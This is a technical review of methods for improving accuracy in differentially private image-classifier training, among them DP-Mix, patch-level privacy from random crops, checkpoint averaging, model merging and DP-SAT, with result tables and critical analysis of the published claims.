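Pairing alone lowered accuracy by almost 23 points, a large drop for a doubling of the noise, but pairing also weakens the signal. A batch of 4,096 contains only 2,048 pairs, and each pair can contribute at most C, so the maximum signal halves. With twice the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio can fall to a quarter. Within the paired setting, mixup improved accuracy by 0.4 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs, although Bao and colleagues describe the benefit as clear.

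### DP-Mix: blending an image with itself

Their own method, DP-Mix, avoids pairs of private images. For each private image in the batch, it works as follows:

1. Make a set of altered copies with random flips and crops, normally 16.
2. In one version of the method, add synthetic images from a pool that the researchers generated before training.
3. Draw random pairs from this set and blend each pair with the mixup formula, normally 16 to 18 times.
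4. Compute the gradients of all the copies, synthetic images and blends, average them, and clip the average to C. The noise and the update are the same as in DP-SGD.

DP-Mix-Self, the version without synthetic images, blends versions of a single private image, so the label stays the same. Because no other private image is involved, the earlier proof still applies and sensitivity is still C.

Bao and colleagues trained WRN-16-4 from scratch on three datasets, one of which, EuroSAT, consists of satellite images of land in ten classes:

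| Dataset | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Self-augmentation | 56.8% | 62.9% | 69.5% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-Mix-Self | 57.2% | 64.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-augmentation | 13.3% | 20.9% | 31.8% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DP-Mix-Self | 14.1% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| EuroSAT | Self-augmentation | 75.4% | 81.1% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| EuroSAT | DP-Mix-Self | 75.7% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% |

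DP-Mix-Self was more accurate than self-augmentation in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. It used 32 pictures per image while self-augmentation used 16, but this doesn't explain the difference, since self-augmentation with 32 copies reached only 78.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

Gains this small are hard to distinguish from random variation between runs. Bao and Bindschaedler, two of the DP-Mix team, trained the same network with 500 random seeds and found that accuracy usually varies more between runs in private training than in ordinary training. In one comparison, the best and worst private runs were 5.57 points apart, against 3.61 for non-private runs. Their rule of thumb is that detecting a gain reliably takes 16/d² paired runs, where d is the gain divided by the standard deviation. By this rule, about three runs are enough for the gain of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but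 the gain of 0.4 points at ε = 1 would need about twenty. The DP-Mix figures are averages of at least three runs, so each result at ε = 1 is weak evidence on its own, although it helps that all three are in the same direction.

The same replication covered eleven methods, including DP-Mix and the recipe of De and colleagues. All eleven gave results consistent with the published ones in the original settings, but only seven fully met their published claims on new datasets or architectures.

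DP-Mix also adds a lot of training time for a point of accuracy. Fine-tuning one network for ten passes took 2 hours 12 minutes with self-augmentation and 7 hours 33 minutes with DP-Mix-Self.

### Blending with generated images

The other version, DP-Mix-Diff, draws its synthetic images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. The prompt is "a photo of a" followed by the name of a class. The generator never sees the private images, so its pictures use none of the privacy budget. (The pool had as many pictures as the private dataset, however. It would be cleaner to fix its size in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the number of private images.)

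Bao and colleagues tested this version on networks that had already learned from public images, training only the last layer privately. Three more datasets come in here: Caltech-256 (everyday objects), SUN397 (scenes) and Oxford Pet (breeds of cats and dogs). These are the results for one of the two networks, a vision transformer:

| Dataset | ε | Self-augmentation | DP-Mix-Self | DP-Mix-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
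| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96.5% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 79.3% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| EuroSAT | 1 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| EuroSAT | 8 | 95.5% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 1 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 89.7% |
| Caltech-256 | 8 | 93.2% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| SUN397 | 1 | 72.7% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
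| Oxford Pet | 1 | 72.2% | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| Oxford Pet | 8 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.4% |

Generated images helped most where private data were scarce and the privacy budget was strict. Accuracy on Oxford Pet, which has only about 100 training images per breed, rose by 11 points at ε = 1. Generated images lowered accuracy on EuroSAT, probably because the generator is poor at producing satellite photographs. By a standard measure of how different two sets of images look, the distance between generated and real images was 164 for EuroSAT but only 25 for Caltech-256.

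The generator brings in outside data, which could make the comparison with self-augmentation unfair. Bao and colleagues therefore chose classifiers pretrained on LAION-2B, the same public dataset used to train the generator. They also tried training on the generated images first and then fine-tuning privately. On Caltech-256 at ε = 2, this reached 81.5% accuracy, against 91.8% for DP-Mix-Diff. They conclude that the benefit comes from how DP-Mix-Diff uses the images, not from access to them.

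It doesn't follow from that experiment alone, because 81.5% is also well below the 89.7% of plain self-augmentation. The first round of training evidently made the network worse, which suggests a poor procedure more than useless images. Two of their other results support the objection. In one, they trained on half of each private dataset and blended in either generated images or the other half, which they treated as public. On Caltech-256 at ε = 2, accuracy was 76.0% with neither, 81.9% with generated images and 82.3% with real ones, so the generated images helped almost as much as real extra data.

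In the other, they left out the private copies and blended only generated images with each other. They say no private image then contributes to the gradient, yet the network reached 80.9% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, ahead of self-augmentation's 79.3%. The gains of DP-Mix-Diff come largely from outside data, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. If LAION-2B contained some of the private images, the generator could reveal them whatever the value of ε. Bao and colleagues know of no overlap between LAION-2B and their six datasets.

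### When cropping itself adds privacy

In all these methods, augmentation leaves ε unchanged. Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*, show that random crops can lower it if the sensitive content fills only part of the image, such as a number plate in a street photograph. If the crop misses the plate, the plate can't affect the gradient. Privacy accounting already includes the chance that an image is missing from a batch, and their analysis adds the chance that the plate is missing from the crop.

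For a patch of w by h pixels in an image of W by H pixels, and a square crop with sides of c pixels, the chance that the crop touches the patch is at most

p = (c + w − 1)/(W − c + 1) · (c + h − 1)/(H − c + 1),

with each fraction capped at 1. This is the value for a patch in the centre, the worst case, because the guarantee has to hold wherever the plate is. Touching a single pixel counts as full exposure, since even one pixel could change the gradient completely.

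Their main experiments used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes measuring 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, with crops of 505 by 505 and an assumed patch of 10 by 10. The fractions are 514/1,544 and 514/520, and their product, p, is about 0.33. With batches of 200 from 2,975 images, the sampling rate falls from 6.7% for the whole image to an effective 2.2% for the patch. By the total-noise rule of Sander and colleagues, this cuts ε to about a third when σ is above 2, without any change to the training run.

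However, the smaller ε comes with a weaker guarantee. Neighbouring datasets usually differ in a whole image, but here they differ only inside one small rectangle of one image. The guarantee therefore limits what an attacker can learn about the characters on the plate. It doesn't give the same protection against finding out that the photograph was in the training set, or against learning about anything spread across the rest of the picture. The same run still has a whole-image guarantee, with the larger ε.

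The user also has to choose the patch size in advance. If a face is larger than the assumed patch, the stated ε is too low, and if an image contains several plates, the analysis has to cover them together. Durmaz and colleagues advise assuming a larger patch when in doubt, or using the whole-image guarantee instead.

They used the saving to add less noise at a given ε. Their main task was segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. On Cityscapes, over values of ε from 5 to 100, the score rose by a relative average of more than 40% for one network and more than 110% for another, though the error bars partly overlapped for the first. The comparison is between a patch-level ε and a whole-image ε of the same size, so the improvement depends on accepting the weaker guarantee. That may be reasonable for street scenes,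 where plates and faces are the main concern, but it would be a poor choice for a medical scan if the patient's presence in the dataset is itself the secret.

For image classification, cropping improved accuracy on photographs of textures, although the advantage shrank at ε = 1, where noise overwhelmed both methods. Cropping is less suited to small images. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, crops of 10 by 10 reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4% to 26.0% before any privacy noise was added. The four-pixel shifts used on CIFAR-10 are too small to change ε, because they never remove the centre of the image and so p is 1.

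Patch-level privacy also conflicts with augmentation multiplicity, because its analysis assumes one crop per image per step. With K independent crops, the plate can affect the averaged gradient if any crop overlaps it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.33, this is 55% with two crops and 99.8% with sixteen, which leaves almost none of the extra privacy.

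## What does averaging the weights add?

Augmentation multiplicity averages gradients over copies of one image within a single step. Parameter averaging works across steps: the network predicts with an average of its weights over many steps of the same run, instead of the weights from the last step. De and colleagues use an exponential moving average (EMA):

w̄ₜ = β·w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·wₜ,

where wₜ holds the weights after step t and the decay β is a number slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, the newest weights make up 1% of the average, the weights from the step before 0.99%, and so on back through the run. DP-SGD doesn't use the average during training, so the run itself is unchanged.

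### Why averaging is free

The privacy accountant computes ε as though the attacker could see every noisy gradient. Anyone who knows the starting weights and all the noisy gradients can reconstruct the model at every step. The stated ε therefore already covers publishing all these intermediate models, called checkpoints. Averaging checkpoints is post-processing, so it doesn't change ε.

Choosing β can weaken the privacy guarantee. *Recycling Scraps* (Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a private search over training settings raises ε. Searching 72 combinations raises an ε of 1 to 2.62, and trying six values of β with each combination raises it to 2.98. Starting from ε = 8, the figures are 16.08 and 18.34. The extra increase from β looks avoidable, because all six averages come from the same run and comparing them on public images is only more post-processing. Like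 De and colleagues, Shejwalkar and colleagues leave the search out of the ε they report.

### How much noise an average removes

Suppose a single weight has come close to its best value, and the gradient noise keeps pushing it around. If the loss has curvature h there, each step multiplies the distance from the best value by a = 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise. Weights j steps apart then have correlation aʲ. If one weight has variance s², the variance of a long-running EMA is

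s²(1 − β)² Σᵢ Σⱼ βⁱ⁺ʲ a^|i−j| = s² · (1 − β)(1 + aβ) / ((1 + β)(1 − aβ)).

For a = 0.9 and β = 0.99, the fraction is (0.01 × 1.891) / (1.99 × 0.109), or about 0.087, so the standard deviation falls to about 30% of its former value. If successive weights were independent (a = 0), it would fall to 7%.

Averaging the weights helps more when noise makes up more of the model's error. Suppose unfinished training contributes 1 unit of squared error in both ordinary and private training, while noise contributes 0.04 units in ordinary training and 4 in private training. Averaging lowers the total from 1.04 to 1.003 in ordinary training and from 5 to 1.35 in private training.

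A theorem also gives some support for averaging when the loss is convex, where every local minimum is a global one. With suitable settings, Shejwalkar and colleagues' best upper bound on excess training loss is larger for the last model than for an average by a factor of log n, where n is the number of training examples. The measured gains are better evidence, because a gap between upper bounds doesn't establish a gap between the actual losses, and neural networks' losses aren't convex.

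### When the window is too long

An average also contains older, worse weights. If the weights move steadily in one direction, the EMA trails them by β/(1 − β) steps, which is 99 steps for β = 0.99 and almost 10,000 for β = 0.9999. A CIFAR-10 run at ε = 1 lasts only 875 steps, so with β = 0.9999 throughout, the random starting weights would make up 92% of the final average.

The usual protection is a warm-up, which replaces β at step t by the smaller of β and (1 + t)/(10 + t). The second quantity only reaches 0.99 at step 890, so in an 875-step run every β from 0.99 upwards gives the same average. This explains an otherwise odd result in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tuning at ε = 1: accuracy was 56.06% at β = 0.99 and 56.05% at 0.999. The best value they tried, 0.95, gave 56.61%. (Their printed formula puts β on the newest weights. That must be a slip, since β = 0.999 would then mean almost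 no averaging, and accuracy would have been close to the last model's 52.83%.)

They also tried a plain average of the last k checkpoints, which shows the effect of window length more directly:

| Checkpoints averaged (k) | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (last model) | 52.8% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 56.0% | 78.4% |
| 30 | 56.4% | 79.4% |
| 40 | 56.6% | 79.2% |
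| 100 | 56.3% | 78.7% |

An average of 40 checkpoints trails the newest weights by 19.5 steps, and an EMA with β = 0.95 trails by 19, so both methods work best with about the same amount of averaging at ε = 1. The steep rise at k = 3 is more surprising, because if successive weights had a correlation of 0.9 in every direction, averaging three would lower the variance by only 9%. Much of the harmful noise is probably in directions of high curvature, where successive weights are much less correlated.

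### What the CIFAR experiments found

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several ways of using checkpoints. Besides averaging weights, they averaged the class probabilities that the last k checkpoints give for a test image, or took a majority vote over their predicted labels. They also tried using the averaged weights during training, so that from a chosen step onwards DP-SGD computes each gradient at the current average and takes its next step from there. This doesn't change ε, because the averaging is post-processing and the step that follows is an ordinary private one.

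For CIFAR-10, they trained WRN-16-4 from scratch using De and colleagues' recipe (batches of 4,096, 16 augmented copies per image, C = 1). For CIFAR-100, they privately trained only the last layer of a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, using batches of 16,384. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
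| Last model | 52.83% | 77.18% | 75.51% | 80.81% |
| EMA, usual β | 56.00% | 79.16% | 75.13% | 80.88% |
| EMA, tuned β | 56.61% | 79.41% | 75.42% | 80.88% |
| Average of last k weights | 56.62% | 79.39% | 75.62% | 80.83% |
| Average of outputs | 56.68% | 79.40% | 75.51% | 80.92% |
| Majority vote | 56.40% | 79.34% | 75.57% | 80.82% |
| Training on EMA | 56.24% | 78.98% | 75.58% | 81.23% |
| Training on last-k averages | 57.51% | 79.96% | 76.18% | 81.54% |

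On CIFAR-10, averaging after training added up to 3.9 points at ε = 1 and 2.2 at ε = 8, which fits the idea that it helps more when there is more noise. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs at ε = 1, from 2.2 points for the last model to 0.9 for the tuned EMA. Averaging outputs was no better than averaging weights, and it requires running dozens of networks on every test image.

There was little to gain from weight averaging on CIFAR-100, because the last model's results varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs, leaving little noise to remove. At ε = 1 the tuned EMA was slightly worse than the last model, at 75.42% against 75.51%, although the paper states that all the proposed methods improve on the last model.

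Averaging during the public stage gave a much larger gain on CIFAR-100. Starting private training from the EMA of the ImageNet weights instead of the last weights raised accuracy from 70.3% to 75.5% at ε = 1 and from 77.6% to 80.8% at ε = 8. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave explaining this gain to later work.

Their evidence that noise explains the gain from averaging is mixed outside images. On a next-word prediction task, averaging the last k weights added 0.57 points without privacy and 0.42 at ε = 8.2. Each step used data from only 100 users, so non-private training was probably noisy too.

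Small differences in the table deserve some caution. For CIFAR-10, each tuned method's reported test accuracy equals the highest value in its tuning results, which suggests that β and k were chosen by test accuracy. This would inflate the tuned methods' accuracy by perhaps a few tenths of a point and would most affect the comparison with the usual EMA.

Training on averaged weights scored 0.9 points higher than averaging after training, but some of that gain may come from a better schedule. For CIFAR-10, the best version averaged only the last two checkpoints, starting at step 400 of 568 for ε = 1. If the gradient stays constant, this moves the weights two-thirds as far per step as normal DP-SGD, much like cutting the learning rate by a third. The ε = 1 runs also used σ = 8, while the baseline used σ = 10 and more steps. The paper doesn't report a comparison with lowering the learning rate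 at the same step.

The largest gains came from an artificial setting in which the training data alternated gradually between the even-numbered and odd-numbered classes of CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, the last model scored 60.7%, the usual EMA 78.0% and training on averages 79.2%. The last model is biased towards the classes it was just trained on, and averaging over part of the cycle evens this out. The result is relevant to data that arrive in daily cycles, such as data from phones in different time zones, but is weak evidence about shuffled or randomly sampled image collections.

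### Estimating uncertainty from one run

The noise in private training also makes individual predictions less certain. Training many models and comparing their predictions measures this uncertainty directly, but each extra run uses more of the privacy budget. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead use the last checkpoints of one run as substitutes for separate models.

For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature), they prove that the expected variance between checkpoints approaches the true variance. The error shrinks exponentially with longer training before the first checkpoint and wider gaps between checkpoints. In a simulation with one weight and 128 steps, discarding the first 64 steps and then using every second checkpoint worked best.

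For neural networks, they compared the method with 101 separate runs, each with the full privacy budget. The method used successive checkpoints, without gaps, and its 95% confidence intervals were too narrow. The intervals from separate runs were up to twice as wide for next-word prediction and up to four times as wide for CIFAR-10.

Correlation between successive weights explains part of this. In the one-weight example with a = 0.9, the variance among ten successive weights averages only 30% of the true variance. A single run may also miss solutions that other runs would reach. The method therefore gives a rough lower limit on the uncertainty, which is useful for flagging unstable predictions but can't show that a prediction is stable.

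### Smoothing the gradients instead

Averaging can also act on the gradients. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering*, smooth them both before and after the noise enters:

1. For each image in the batch, compute its gradient at the last k versions of the model and take a weighted average that favours recent versions.
2. Clip this average to C, add the clipped averages together and add noise as usual.
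3. Pass the noisy result through a low-pass filter, which mixes it with earlier noisy results and filter outputs. This keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones.

Averaging before clipping leaves the sensitivity at C, as it does with augmentation multiplicity. The privacy accounting already covers the earlier models, and the filter is post-processing.

The filter is closely related to the EMA of the weights. If gradients didn't depend on the weights, summing an EMA of the gradients would give exactly the same final weights as taking an EMA of their running sum. In both cases, the newest update counts for 1 − β and old updates count almost fully. The methods differ in real training because filtering changes the weights at which later gradients are computed, while an EMA taken after training doesn't.

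The smoothing before clipping aims to reduce clipping bias. According to Xu and colleagues, it divides the variance of an image's gradient around the true average by

ρ² = (1 + β)(1 − βᵏ) / ((1 − β)(1 + βᵏ)),

which approaches k as β approaches 1. The proof assumes that an image's deviation from the average gradient is uncorrelated from one step to the next. They cite earlier work as support, but this is hard to accept for small steps. A mislabelled cat that produces an unusual gradient now will produce nearly the same one after a tiny change in the weights.

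With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 41.0% at ε = 1 and from 47.7% to 51.5% at ε = 8. A method using only the low-pass filter reached 35.8% and 48.4%, so the smoothing before clipping seems to matter more than the filter. In one CIFAR-10 test with ε above 6, removing the filter raised the full method's accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

The paper's text gives about 31% for the transformer at ε = 1, but its table gives 41.0%. Even the best CIFAR-10 result at ε = 1, about 50% with a residual network, is below the 56% that De and colleagues' recipe reaches with an ordinary EMA. These experiments don't show whether gradient smoothing would improve that recipe.

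### Stochastic weight averaging and merged models

Stochastic weight averaging, an older method from non-private training, takes an equal average of checkpoints from late in a run. This is close to averaging the last k weights, but the checkpoints are usually further apart. Indri, Drucks and Gärtner adapted the method to private learning in a 2023 workshop paper and found that it can improve performance and reduce variance, according to *Differentially Private Model Merging* (Yin, Zaheer and Li, 2026).

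Yin and colleagues study how to merge models from separate private training runs on the same data. Their main aim is to let an organisation that has trained models at several values of ε produce one at a value in between, if it later needs one, without another training run.

Merging models from separate runs adds privacy loss, because each run uses the private data again. If nothing is known about the runs except their privacy guarantees, releasing a weighted average of N models can incur as much privacy loss as publishing all N. The proof uses models that store their information in different weights, so the average preserves all of it.

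For DP-SGD with the whole dataset in every batch, they derive a more specific bound. At Rényi order α, one step costs at most

α(Σᵢ λᵢηᵢΔᵢ)² / (2 Σᵢ (λᵢηᵢσᵢCᵢ)²),

where λᵢ is model i's share of the average and Δᵢ is the sensitivity of its gradient. For N identical runs with equal shares, this is N times the cost of one run, so the bound saves nothing over publishing them all. An image affects every run, so averaging keeps its effect while the independent noise shrinks by a factor of √N.

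Merging four models, each with ε = 2, gives a total ε of about 4.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by the total-noise formula. Raising ε from 2 to 4 added 6.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the self-augmentation runs of Bao and colleagues. Merging would have to add more than that to beat a single run with the larger privacy budget, which seems unlikely.

Merging sometimes produced a model better than any of its inputs. In this CIFAR-10 experiment, Yin and colleagues first trained a network without privacy on half of the training images, then made several private versions of it with the other half, so the privacy guarantee covers only that second half. A shared starting point probably matters, since networks from different random starts can store the same pattern in different places.

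They also consider publishing one model chosen at random. This is never less private than publishing the least private candidate, but its expected accuracy is only the weighted mean of the candidates' accuracies. Averaging checkpoints from one run differs from both methods. An average of an earlier and a later checkpoint scales down the updates between them, and the privacy accounting doesn't depend on the learning rate. The average therefore has the same ε as the later checkpoint.

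### If only the last model is published

Most organisations publish or deploy only one model, so the standard assumption that attackers see every checkpoint is pessimistic. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, review proofs that hiding the intermediate models can greatly improve the privacy guarantee. In these proofs, ε levels off as training continues, while the standard ε keeps growing. But the proofs need strong conditions such as convexity, so they don't apply to neural networks.

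As a rough guide for networks, Steinke and colleagues calculate what ε would be if every loss were linear. Each gradient is then constant, and the last model is just the starting point plus a sum of gradients and noise. With C = 1, the attacker has to distinguish

Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where the binomial term counts how often the target image entered a batch. In one language-model experiment with batches of 512, this gave ε = 6.0 where the standard analysis gave 26. It is a heuristic, not a guarantee. They construct datasets for which the last model encodes the whole run, so that hiding the checkpoints achieves nothing.

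For the CIFAR-10 recipe, the heuristic predicts a much smaller benefit. The ratio of the target image's average shift to the noise is q√T/σ, which also determines the standard ε under the total-noise rule. At ε = 1, the shift is about 72 and the noise about 296, whether or not the attacker sees the checkpoints.

A privacy guarantee for only the last model doesn't automatically cover an average of checkpoints, which is a different output. With linear losses, the average would be safe enough, because the last model contains every update in full and the exponential moving average (EMA) only reduces the share of recent ones. For 875 steps and β = 0.99, the ratio of shift to noise is about 3% lower for the average than for the last model.

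Curved losses can reverse this. In the one-weight example with a = 0.9, suppose the target image pushes the weight in the same direction at every step, by one standard deviation of that step's noise. After 875 steps, the ratio of shift to noise is 4.4 for the last model, 14.8 for the EMA and 29.6 for an attacker who sees everything. The effect of the earlier pushes has largely faded from the last model, but averaging recovers evidence of them. Averaging also lowers the noise, which makes the model more accurate but the image's effect easier to detect.

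In this example, a guarantee calculated for the last model would therefore be much too optimistic for the average. Anyone who publishes averaged weights should quote the standard ε unless a new proof covers the average. De et al. and Shejwalkar et al. both use the standard analysis, so their averaged models keep the stated guarantees.

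## Do flat-minimum methods and ordinary regularisers help?

Weight averaging removes some of the noise already in a model. Flat-minimum methods are instead meant to steer training towards weights where a small change barely affects the loss, so that noise does less harm. Reported accuracy gains in image classification mostly range from zero to about three percentage points, and it is doubtful that flatness explains them.

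### Why a flat region should tolerate noise

The sharpness of a loss is its curvature in the most curved direction. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², the sharpness is h. If noise pushes this weight 0.1 away from its best value, the loss rises by 0.005 when h = 1 and by 0.5 when h = 100.

*Differentially Private Sharpness-Aware Training* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives two theorems in favour of flat regions. In the first, the noise in one step changes the next gradient by at most the learning rate times the sharpness times the length of the noise. In the second, gradients near a minimum are shorter when the minimum is flat, so clipping distorts fewer of them. The second proof assumes that every image's gradient is zero at the minimum, which is true only if the model fits each image perfectly.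 At an ordinary minimum, the individual gradients cancel out without each being zero, and private models that misclassify a fifth of their training images are far from a perfect fit.

The simple picture also leaves out that a steep valley pulls the weight back harder. In the one-weight example used for averaging, each step multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 − ηh and adds noise, here with variance u². In the long run, the noise raises the average loss by

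½h · u² / (1 − (1 − ηh)²).

With η = 1, this is 0.25u² at h = 0.01, 0.26u² at h = 0.1 and 5.0u² at h = 1.9. Sharpness hardly matters over most of the range, but it greatly increases the value near h = 2/η, where each step moves the weight almost as far past the minimum as it was before. Very flat directions have an advantage in short runs, because training stops before much noise has built up in them.

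### Smoothing the loss with random shifts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DPlis*, made the first of these attempts. They replaced the loss at w by its average over random shifts of the weights:

L_smooth(w) = E[L(w + Δ)], where Δ is Gaussian noise.

This averaging mostly removes narrow valleys from the loss but keeps wide ones. In a toy problem with two weights and two minima, one sharp and one flat, DP-SGD could end near either minimum, but with the smoothed loss it ended near the flat one.

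For each image in the batch, the program draws K random shifts, computes the image's gradient at each shifted set of weights, averages the K gradients and clips the average to C. The shifts don't depend on the images, so the proof for augmentation multiplicity applies here and ε stays the same. The shifts are R times as large as the noise that one training step adds. Since noise accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, shifts with R = 10 are about as large as the noise from 100 steps.

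On CIFAR-10, with K = 10 and a small convolutional network, the results were:

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 7 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 49.7% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| DPlis, R = 10 | 50.1% | 60.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| DPlis, best R | 50.9% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 64.7% |

Each figure comes from one run, and choosing the best R after seeing the results inflates the last row. But Wang and colleagues also repeated the runs at ε = 5 and ε = 10 five times, and at both values the worst run with smoothing beat the best run without it, so the gain is real in this setting. The setting is weak, however, with batches of 256 and accuracy far below the 79.5% that De and colleagues' recipe reaches at ε = 8. Smoothing also requires ten times as many gradient computations.

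In their experiments, a fully connected network got worse as private training went on, with accuracy falling from 43.9% at ε = 2 to 41.1% at ε = 10. Their CIFAR-10 training curves show that accuracy on the training images could fall as well, so this wasn't overfitting. They suggest that training had moved into sharper regions, where the weights were no longer robust to the noise. The same thing happens in the one-weight example as h approaches 2/η. With smoothing and the best R, accuracy instead rose from 44.3% to 47.0%. Lowering the learning rate late in training might also have worked, since it reduces both the noise per step and ηh, but they kept the learning rate fixed.

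### Sharpness-aware minimisation, and why it costs privacy

Random shifts are an inefficient way to find out how steep the surroundings are, because most directions in a large network are nearly flat. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced for ordinary training in 2020, looks in the steepest direction instead. Each training step has two parts:

1. Ascent: compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and move a fixed distance ρ uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖.
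2. Descent: compute the gradient at this new point, return to w and take the usual step with the new gradient.

To first order, the second gradient equals g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of the loss L. This is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, so SAM in effect penalises regions where the loss is steep.

Both gradients use the same batch, so adding noise only to the second would not make the step private. Removing one image would change the uphill direction, and with it the point at which every other image's gradient is computed. The sum of the clipped gradients could then change by far more than C, as it can with batch normalisation. A direct private version, DP-SAM, therefore has to clip and add noise twice per step.

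According to Park and colleagues, this doubles the privacy budget to (2ε, 2δ). They calculate that DP-SAM needs either 2.06 times the noise or 24% of the steps to stay within the original budget. They chose fewer steps, which cut training on CIFAR-10 from 30 passes through the data to about seven.

This penalty looks too large. Two sums from the same batch, each with sensitivity C and noise σC, are equivalent to one longer vector with sensitivity √2·C and the same noise. Multiplying σ by 1.41 should be enough to restore the original ε. DP-SAM would still lose some accuracy, but less than the experiments suggest.

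### DP-SAT: reusing the last noisy gradient

DP-SAT, their alternative, takes its uphill direction from the previous step:

1. Take the noisy gradient g̃ₜ₋₁ that the previous step used, and scale it to length ρ.
2. Add it to the current weights, which gives a temporary point wₜ + ρg̃ₜ₋₁/‖g̃ₜ₋₁‖.
3. Sample a new batch and compute each image's gradient at the temporary point.
4. Clip and average these gradients and add noise, as in DP-SGD. The result is g̃ₜ.
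5. Go back to wₜ and take the step wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg̃ₜ. Keep g̃ₜ for the next round.

Finding the temporary point is post-processing because it uses only the weights and a noisy gradient whose privacy loss the accountant has already counted. Given the same history, the point is the same whether or not image x is in the training set, so removing x changes only one term in the new sum, by at most C. Each step makes one private query, as in DP-SGD, and takes almost the same time.

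Park and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a network of about half a million weights, designed for private training:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 59.4% | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| DP-SAM, same budget | 45.2% | 58.9% | 63.6% |
| DP-SAM, doubled budget | 60.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| DP-SAT | 60.1% | 67.2% | 69.9% |

The paper's main results list DP-SAM at 54.0%, 60.4% and 61.5% for apparently the same set-up, so it is uncertain exactly how much worse DP-SAM does. DP-SAT gained 0.7 to 1.4 points over DP-SGD. It also did as well as DP-SAM did with twice the budget. This is odd if the uphill direction matters, because DP-SAM computes that direction afresh from the current batch.

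DP-SAT was more accurate than DP-SGD in all the reported experiments that trained from scratch, on four datasets. Part of the margin came from tuning ρ. With ρ fixed at 0.03, the gains for a second CIFAR-10 network shrank from between 0.5 and 1.7 points to between 0.2 and 0.8. When pre-trained networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, DP-SAT gained at most 0.4 points, and it did slightly worse than DP-SGD in two of the eight comparisons. By comparison, switching the optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, gained 2.3 points at ε = 1.

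### Does DP-SAT still help with the full recipe?

A better test is whether DP-SAT still helps when normalisation, large batches, augmentation multiplicity and weight averaging are already in use. In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness*, Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) added DP-SAT last, after these techniques. They trained WRN-16-4 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a larger network, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100. The first row gives the published DP-SGD results of De and colleagues for WRN-16-4.

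| Dataset | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD, De and colleagues | 56.8% | 64.9% | 71.9% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD, Hassanpour and colleagues | 45.1% | 60.2% | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SAT | 45.9% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DP-SGD, Hassanpour and colleagues | 70.0% | 76.2% | 79.3% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DP-SAT | 71.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% | 83.8% |

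DP-SAT gained 0.8 to 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 2.6 on CIFAR-100. These are medians of five runs with small standard deviations, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

The DP-SGD baseline is weak. At ε = 1, it is almost 12 points below the published result for the same network, noise multiplier and batch size, so something else in the set-up must differ. DP-SAT is also worse than the published DP-SGD results at ε = 1 and ε = 2, level with them at ε = 4, and clearly better only at ε = 8, by 1.6 points. Its improvement over this baseline may therefore disappear with a better one.

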